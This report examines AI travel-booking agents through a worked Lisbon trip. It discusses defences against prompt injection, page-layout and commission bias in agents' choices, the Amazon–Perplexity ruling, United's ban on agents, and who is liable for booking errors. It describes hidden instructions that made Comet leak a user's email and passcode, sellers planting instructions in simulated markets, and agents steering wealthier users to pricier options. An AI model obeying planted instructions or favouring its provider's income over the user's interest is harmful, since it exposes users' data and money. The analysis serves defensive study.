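Developers disagree about how far better models can go in preventing prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. The company says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, and it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. It still advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks.

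The results for Opus 5 encouraged a more optimistic view, but they are better evidence for layered defences than for a solution within the model. Attacks succeeded in 11 environments against the model alone and in none with auto mode. The Decoder reported the result with auto mode under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

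Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder. In June 2026 he commented on a challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He still advised against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues want the system's design to guarantee protection, on the principle that information shouldn't become more trusted just because it passes from one agent to another.

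Relying on design makes most sense for steps that the travellers can't undo. Resistance to hidden instructions varies so much between models that a developer who replaces a worker's model could lose most of the protection without noticing. A hotel worker without the passport details, however, can't leak them whatever model it runs on. But applying CaMeL to the whole trip could do more harm through failed bookings than it prevents by blocking attacks, since even the strongest models completed about 14 percentage points fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL. A reasonable compromise for the Lisbon trip would be to let trained models search freely but return only prices, dates and choices from a list, and to reserve the strict separation for the worker that pays.

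## Commercial influence on what the agent chooses

A seller can influence an agent without hidden instructions. For example, a booking site can list one hotel first or label it "top pick", and the agent may choose it even if another would suit the user better. An orchestrator can correct for much of what a site shows it. But the company that provides the agent may also earn more from some bookings than from others, and the orchestrator probably can't correct for that company's interests.

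### How a page changes the choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked agents to pick a good product for a typical person. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as office lamps, in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories. They shuffled the products and randomly varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, so they could separate the effect of each feature from the appeal of the product itself. They then fitted a model that gives every product a score, U:

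```
U = position + labels + a × ln(price) + b × rating
    + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

chance of being chosen = exp(U) / sum of exp(U) for all eight products
```

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and a, the coefficient on the logarithm of price, was -1.623. A product in the top row could cost exp(1.224/1.623), or 2.1, times as much as the same product in the bottom row and have the same chance of being chosen. This ratio was about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models preferred different columns, so no single place on the page was best for all of them.

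The next table shows how three other changes affected a product that started with a 10% chance.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were less likely to choose products labeled as advertising and more likely to choose those the shop itself endorsed. Advertising could still benefit a seller, because it often buys a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row raised a product's score about nine times as much as the "Sponsored" label lowered it.

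Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agent. The researchers had another model rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing features. The rewrites raised these products' share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent, although only a quarter of the individual rewrites had a clear effect.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position effects also persisted when the agents received a plain list of product data, so a travel-booking agent that uses an API instead of a browser would still need protection. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a correction tuned to one version of a model may fail on the next.

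### When the seller has an agent too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which agents bought from other agents. The buying agents searched for businesses, questioned them, received proposals and paid. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer benefited only if the order met every requirement, and benefited more when the price was lower.

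The researchers tested order effects with three identical businesses. Position in the search results hardly affected the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because these agents could ask questions before choosing, whereas those in the mock shop chose straight from the page. But every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose among the contractors, accepting 60% of first proposals and 13.3% of third ones. If agents booking travel behaved this way, a hotel would gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better room.

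Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the buyers with fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not. The ordinary sales tricks worked on those three models as well as the planted instructions.

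Markets like these may soon exist outside simulations. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### Newer tests with hotels and flights

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Five small open models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, but their preferences differed widely. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

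Even models from the same company weighed guest ratings differently. At a typical rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 chose as if one extra point in the guest rating were worth $107, compared with $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Studies of human guests suggest roughly $0 to $61, although they measure slightly different things. If a developer uses GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator and Nano as the worker agent that handles hotels, Nano may leave out the cheaper hotels that GPT-5.4 would have chosen. The dollar values changed with the wording of the prompt, so they are less reliable than the ranking of the models.

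List order had a modest average effect in another hotel experiment, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026). Twelve models, many of them several generations old, chose among five invented hotels. On average, being listed first helped a hotel as much as a price cut of about $12 a night, but one model's preference for the first hotel was about ten times as strong. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent choosing between products took the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when it had little other basis for choosing.

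Agents can also favour expensive options when nobody pays them to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to invented users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for the same request. With Claude Opus 4.8, the flights recommended to wealthier users cost an average of $198 more.

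Some of the price difference might reflect a fair guess at what wealthier people prefer, but some agents chose pricier options for them even when the user had asked for the cheapest. Blocking the financial information reduced the gaps in flight prices from between $92 and $198 to no more than $17. This is another reason not to give the flight worker access to the user's inbox.

### Choosing among four Lisbon hotels

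Suppose the orchestrator searches several booking sites and finds two more hotels, W and Z. The travellers still have up to $750 for a refundable room, and they say they would pay $5 to save a minute's walk to the venue.

| Hotel | Place on its site | Price | Refundable | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | First, labelled "Top pick" | $745 | Yes | 18 minutes |
| X | Sixth | $690 | Yes | 8 minutes |
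| Y | Second | $540 | No | 6 minutes |
| Z | Fourth | $720 | Yes | 5 minutes |

An agent that follows the site's ranking would book W. The orchestrator can avoid this by waiting until every worker has reported or a deadline has passed, so that the fastest site gains nothing. It then removes the labels and shuffles the hotels. Ordinary software rejects Y, because it is not refundable, and scores the others:

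```
score = price + 5 × minutes of walking     (lowest is best)

W: 745 + 90 = 835
X: 690 + 40 = 730
Z: 720 + 25 = 745
```

X wins in any order, so the shuffle makes no difference to this calculation. Shuffling matters when a model has to judge something that software can't easily score, such as which hotel sounds quietest. Even then, one shuffle is not enough, because a model that always took the first hotel would choose W, X and Z a third of the time each. Sites could no longer sell the first place, but travellers would get the best hotel only by luck. The orchestrator should have the model rate each hotel separately, or have it compare them in several orders and treat an answer that changes as unreliable.

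This procedure can't recover a hotel that the workers never saw. If they read only the first page of results, the site's ranking still determines which hotels reach the orchestrator. Searching several sites helps less if they have the same owner. Booking.com, Agoda, Priceline and Kayak belong to one group, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026).

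### How the provider gets paid

The orchestrator may itself favour certain sellers because its provider can earn money from them. Some sellers pay the provider a commission, which is a share of each sale. Others pay for sponsored results, either to appear in a better position or to be shown at all. A preferred partner has a broader agreement with the provider, which may give the partner prominence in return for lower prices or access to the partner's booking system.

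Even a slight preference for commissions can change a close decision. Suppose Hotel X pays the provider 10%, or $69, and Hotel Z pays 20%, or $144. If the orchestrator subtracts a fraction w of the commission from each score, the comparison becomes

```
X: 730 - 69w
Z: 745 - 144w
```

The agent chooses Z once w exceeds 0.2. The travellers then pay $30 more for a walk that is three minutes shorter. They would probably never notice, because Z is a reasonable hotel.

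A provider that charged every hotel the same percentage would still have a conflict of interest, because it would earn more from more expensive rooms. A flat fee per booking would fix that, but the provider would still earn nothing when the agent correctly reports that no hotel fits.

Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October 2026 that Meta would charge businesses a fee when its AI agent, Muse, helped them complete a sale, Osmonbekov reports. Shopping is already the most common use of Muse. Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*), but that promise concerns the use of data and doesn't rule out Muse favoring businesses that pay.

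Lola's conflict of interest comes from its ownership as well as from fees. Its backer, Booking Holdings, runs what Fortune (2026) calls the world's largest online travel agency. Lola uses the group's own brands and outside partners such as SeatGeek and GetYourGuide, so it could favour the group's sites even if no hotel paid extra for a recommendation. Subscriptions, which OpenAI requires for its dots, weaken the incentive to favour sellers. However, a provider can charge users a subscription and also collect fees from sellers, as Meta plans to do with Muse.

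Providers have a reasonable case for taking commissions, which let people use an agent without paying for it. Muse and Lola both have free versions. Partnerships can also lower prices. 24matins reports that Lola's paid plans offer up to 15% off some four- and five-star hotels, and that the cheaper plan costs about $5 a month with a 12-month commitment. If Hotel Z qualified for the full discount, it would cost $612, or $672 with the $60 subscription, which is still less than X. An agent that ignored every partner offer would miss such savings, so agents should compare the full cost to the user and disregard the provider's income.

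### Whether sponsorship changes recommendations

No public test appears to have measured whether sponsorship changes the recommendations of Muse, Lola or any other deployed booking agent, so the evidence comes from experiments.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an eBook with the help of an AI assistant or a search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that in the two experiments, which had 2,012 participants, an assistant that actively promoted randomly selected sponsored books led many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. The persuaded participants were not significantly less likely to prefer their book to $1. The experiments therefore did not establish that the influence harmed them, although a poor choice of hotel would cost far more than a poor choice of eBook.

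Users may be able to resist some of this influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A prompt of about thirty tokens removed the effect on every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But a provider could design an agent to favour certain sellers in ways a short prompt can't override, such as leaving their competitors out of the search.

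### Checking that an agent is loyal

A loyal agent would choose the same hotel whether or not its provider earned anything from the booking. Before anyone could check this, the provider would have to disclose next to the recommendation what it earns from each option. A general notice that it "may receive commissions" would not tell the Lisbon travellers that Z pays it more than twice as much as X.

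The agent should also keep a record of the hotels it rejected, with their prices, conditions and scores, so that the travellers could see that X had the better score. They could not rely on the agent's explanation alone, because Baig and colleagues found that models' stated reasons only partly matched their preferences, and that list position affected the models' choices although they did not mention it. The record should also list the sites searched, because even a fair comparison of the hotels found can mislead if the search was biased.

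Finally, users should be free to take the agent's advice and buy elsewhere. The agent would have to name the hotel before payment and let them book it directly or through another site. This would limit the harm from a biased recommendation and suit airlines and hotels that want to keep their direct customers. But some users would take the advice without generating a commission, so a provider might need to charge for the search.

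Outsiders can't tell whether an agent favours its provider just by comparing it with other agents. In Kireyev's test, the hotels chosen by GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini differed by $146 a night although no hotel was paying for a recommendation, so an expensive choice does not prove bias. A better test would give one agent the same hotels many times and randomly change which of them paid a commission. If the agent chose a hotel more often when it paid, the commission was affecting the choice. The provider would have to run this test, or give an auditor enough access to run it, and do so again whenever the model or the commercial terms changed.

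## Whether websites must admit agents, and who answers for mistakes

An airline may not want to deal with an AI agent, even one that works only for the traveller. If the airline selling Flight A forbids AI agents, it might block the Lisbon system, sue its provider or cancel the tickets. Two US disputes, one over shopping and one over flights, have begun to establish what a site can do about agents.

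### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A user who has signed in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and buy a product. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts in violation of Amazon's terms and without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

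The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, a company can sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon had reasons to want to know when an agent was using its site. A customer's account holds addresses, saved cards and order history. If an agent passes for an ordinary browser, Amazon can't limit what it does or shut it out when someone discovers a security flaw. Researchers at the browser company Brave had demonstrated such a flaw in August 2025, when they showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet reveal a user's email address and a one-time passcode. Amazon also can't tell whether the customer or the agent placed a disputed order. It argued that online travel agencies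 operate openly and respect an airline's decision about whether to work with them, and that Perplexity should do the same.

According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Both companies could be right, because an agent can be a security risk and also reduce a shop's advertising revenue.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept entering Facebook accounts with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the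 data the agents had collected. By early April the courts had suspended the injunction during the appeal.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning, as described by Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, was roughly as follows.

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant is a tool.
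2. To access a computer is to enter it, or a particular part of it.
3. Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon's.
4. The user therefore enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

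The California claim failed for the same reason. Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, which left the August ruling in place.

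### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Both claims have gone back to the district court, where Amazon can present more evidence about how the Assistant works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling depends on the facts presented. The ruling also binds only federal courts in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, so a court in Boston could decide differently.

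Where the browser runs may matter most for booking agents. OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse run their browsers in the cloud, so a machine the provider controls requests the airline's page. A court might still decide that the user is accessing the site, since the user gave the instruction. But the provider could not argue, as Perplexity did, that its servers never contact the site.

The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone. It lifted an order against Perplexity, but Amazon can still block Comet by technical means if it can detect the agent. Civil-liberties groups had opposed Amazon's broad reading of the CFAA, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so a broad reading could make it a crime to break a website's rules.

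### United's ban

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines changed its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The contract now forbids using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from the airline. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes its definition of an AI agent, which applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Booking Flight A through the Lisbon system would therefore break the contract even if the user checked and approved every detail.

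United's website terms go further. They let search engines index public pages, but they require written permission for AI agents and bar AI systems from basing answers on United's data, according to Southern (2026) in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. Even a worker that only compared fares could therefore need permission.

*AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United reserved the right to cancel any reservation made in violation of the ban. For someone booking a whole trip, this could cost more than the ticket. If United cancelled the reservation after the hotel's free cancellation period had ended, the traveller could also have to pay for the hotel.

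In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), the airline cited security and federal regulation as its reasons for the restriction. Customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose personal data, and the agent may make unintended purchases or spend their frequent-flyer miles. Federal rules also require, for example, that a human acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

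The security argument is strong for agents that sign in to a customer's account, because hidden instructions have often succeeded against some models. It is weaker for an agent that books as a guest with a restricted payment token. The check-in example doesn't justify a ban on booking, because an agent could buy the ticket and leave check-in to the passenger.

United also has a commercial motive. Cross reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing Friend or Foe* describes a similar fear among other airlines that agents could weaken their influence over prices, extras and loyalty. It includes a warning that hotels gave online travel agencies too much power decades ago. A company that earns commissions on its agent's bookings would also have a financial reason to steer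 passengers elsewhere.

Schlappig warns that the broad wording could also affect award search tools, which help travellers find seats they can buy with miles. Raj Ananthanpillai, whose company Trua sells identity verification, told The Record that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens instead (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*). His company would benefit if airlines adopted such tokens. They would address part of United's security concern but not its commercial concern.

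### Why a contract can forbid what the CFAA allows

The Ninth Circuit asked whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers without authorisation. A contract dispute is about whether someone broke an agreement, which they can do even if they accessed the website lawfully. United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* binds anyone who buys a ticket or accepts transportation, so United doesn't have to show that anyone hacked its computers to claim a breach.

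The August ruling may help an airline against its own passengers. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user is probably also the one breaking its terms. An airline would have little reason to sue a passenger who paid the full fare, since it would struggle to show a loss. It is more likely to cancel the ticket or close the passenger's frequent-flyer account.

To enforce its terms against the agent's provider, an airline must show that the provider also accepted them. Southwest Airlines sued Kiwi.com, a travel agency that sold its flights without permission. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas ordered Kiwi.com to stop, finding that Southwest would probably win its claim for breach of contract because Kiwi.com had known about the terms and kept using the site. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar dispute in 2015, between Ryanair and the comparison site operator PR Aviation, over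 flight data that the EU's database law did not protect. It held that the law did not prevent Ryanair from restricting the use of that data by contract.

These cases involved companies that resold or compared flights on a large scale. A court might treat an agent differently if it is buying two seats for its own user, and consumer law may limit what an airline can put in its standard terms. United's clause is less than a month old and appears untested in court.

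### What other airlines and travel sites allow

American Airlines (2025) restricted agents almost two years before United. Its website terms require customers to confirm that they aren't accessing the site through a third-party service that lacks written permission. A separate clause makes customers who use an AI tool responsible for everything it does. Together, these clauses seem to allow some use of software that customers run themselves, but not of an unapproved service such as a cloud agent.

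An agent that had permission to search could still break American's other rules. American doesn't accept virtual credit cards, which may rule out the one-time card numbers that Muse can use. If a customer has several reservations to the same place around the same date, American may cancel all of them without notice, so an agent that accidentally books twice could leave the travellers with no flight. American forbids customers from giving their confirmation code to an unapproved service, which would prevent the orchestrator from using it to verify the booking. American can also charge a company, though not an individual, $500 for each prohibited commercial booking.

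Delta's terms for its own AI service forbid unauthorised access and automated tools that overload its servers. They cover only that service, so they don't establish whether an outside agent may book a Delta flight.

Online travel agencies have been more welcoming to agents. Booking.com takes part in Google's test, and eDreams ODIGEO accepts verified agents. In *Is the Airline Industry Ready for Agent-Led Bookings*, the consultancy Bain found that language models often sent users to online travel agencies even when a traditional airline was their first choice. Bain attributes this to the agencies' cleaner, more structured data. An airline that closed only its own website to agents might therefore push them towards the intermediaries it wants to avoid. United has tried to prevent this by extending its restrictions to travel agencies and aggregators, so an agent that uses an agency's API could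 still need United's permission.

### How a site recognises an agent

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to put its name in the "user agent" field that every browser sends with a request, but any program can copy another's name. A site can also publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid, though compliance is voluntary.

Signed requests are harder to fake. The agent signs each one with its provider's secret key, much as a user's device signs a mandate. A simplified request might look like this:

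```
request:   flights, BOS to LIS, 2 adults
agent:     travel-agent.example
created:   10:00:00
expires:   10:01:00
signature: covers all of the lines above
```

The airline looks up the provider's public key and checks that the signature matches and that the request hasn't expired. It can then admit the agent, limit it to certain pages or refuse it. The short expiry time makes it harder for someone to copy a valid request and reuse it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol works broadly this way. However, an agent misled by a hidden instruction can still sign its requests correctly.

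Sites can also look for agents that don't identify themselves. They may check whether a request comes from a data centre, whether the mouse movements look human or whether the visitor can solve a puzzle. A cloud browser is easier to detect than Comet, which uses the customer's own computer and internet connection. These checks can also block real customers, such as people who browse through a company network.

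If agents book through an approved partner channel, such as an airline's API, the airline does not need to detect them. This gives the airline the most control, but small developers may never get access.

If a site blocks every agent that signs its requests, agents that identify themselves are at a disadvantage to disguised ones, which can still get in. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves would be more persuasive if it came with published conditions for admitting them. An orchestrator should check each site's terms before it assigns a worker. If the site lets agents search but not book, the orchestrator can send the user a link to complete the purchase.

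### Who pays when the agent books the wrong week

Suppose the user gave the right dates, but the orchestrator sent both workers dates for the following week, so the system bought Flight A and booked Hotel X for the wrong week. The airline and the hotel have supplied what the agent ordered. Cancelling the flight costs $400, and the right flight may now cost more.

An agent's bookings are probably binding. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The official commentary treats such an agent as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for what it does. The drafters had simpler programs in mind, but a court could easily apply the same principle to a foundation model.

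The Act lets an individual undo an error they made in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return anything they received and not have benefited from it. This rule is unlikely to help the Lisbon travellers, because their own agent made the error and most booking sites show the dates before payment.

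The general law of mistake is also unlikely to help. In the United States, one party's mistake can make a contract voidable if, among other conditions, the other party had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. A hotel has no reason to suspect that an ordinary three-night booking is a mistake. When both sides use software, it may not be clear whose knowledge matters. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake and upheld the trades.

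In 2024, the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a model law that offers countries an optional rule for unexpected actions by automated systems. Under the rule, a seller could not rely on an action by a user's agent if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this. The rule might protect a user whose agent booked 30 rooms for two people, but not one whose agent booked the wrong week.

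A card dispute would probably fail as well. US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and this user gave the agent authority to buy a trip. A bank may side with the user if the user had told the agent not to buy anything, or if the hotel charged more than the agreed price. A signed mandate or a saved approval would help show what the user allowed.

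The user could also claim against the agent's provider, whose software caused the loss. But providers limit their liability in their terms. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped it at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, which is less than the fee for cancelling Flight A.

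The table gives the most likely outcome for several versions of the mistake, assuming US law and no special terms.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The user typed the wrong dates | The user |
| The orchestrator changed the dates | The user, with a limited claim against the provider |
| The hotel's site displayed the wrong cancellation terms | The hotel |
| The hotel recorded different dates from those the agent submitted | The hotel |
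| A hidden instruction made the agent change the dates | Unclear; it may depend on whose security failed |

European law gives some travellers a better claim. The Package Travel Directive of 2015 makes a business that agrees to arrange a package booking liable for errors made during booking, unless the traveller caused them. A provider whose agent combined a flight and a hotel might count as such a business, though this appears to be untested. Travellers who booked from Boston through an American provider probably could not rely on the directive.

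### What sellers must answer for

A seller is responsible for its own software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the website correctly stated that Air Canada didn't give the reduction after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

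In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

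The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned the seller's chatbot, whereas the Lisbon agent acts for the buyer. If Hotel X's chatbot wrongly promised the hotel worker a refund, the travellers could argue that the hotel had misled them, but they would have to persuade a court that a false statement read only by their software counts as one they relied on. Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and a booking agent should also save screenshots of such answers.

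Sellers have few duties to customers who choose the wrong dates. The US rule on 24-hour holds and cancellations covers only direct bookings, so customers may lose that protection if their agent books through an intermediary. In the EU, customers can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not from a hotel booking for specific dates or a plane ticket. However, websites there must let customers find and correct input errors before ordering.

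### Regulators' guidance in 2025 and 2026

The clearest guidance on agents and consumers comes from the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, which told businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, just as they are for their employees, even if another company built the agent. A British hotel would therefore be responsible for a false promise about refunds made by a supplier's chatbot. The provider of a booking agent would also have to avoid misleading its users, for example about whether the agent compares the whole market. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, took a similar view of personal data in a January 2026 report on agents.

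American agencies have addressed narrower problems. Since May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission rule has required hotels and other short-term lodging to display the total price, including mandatory fees, whenever they advertise a price. This makes it easier for an agent to compare Hotels X and Y, but doesn't determine who pays if it books the wrong one. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how to identify them and establish what they may do. Those standards could eventually support signed requests, but would not oblige an airline to accept such requests.

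The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the $400 cancellation fee.
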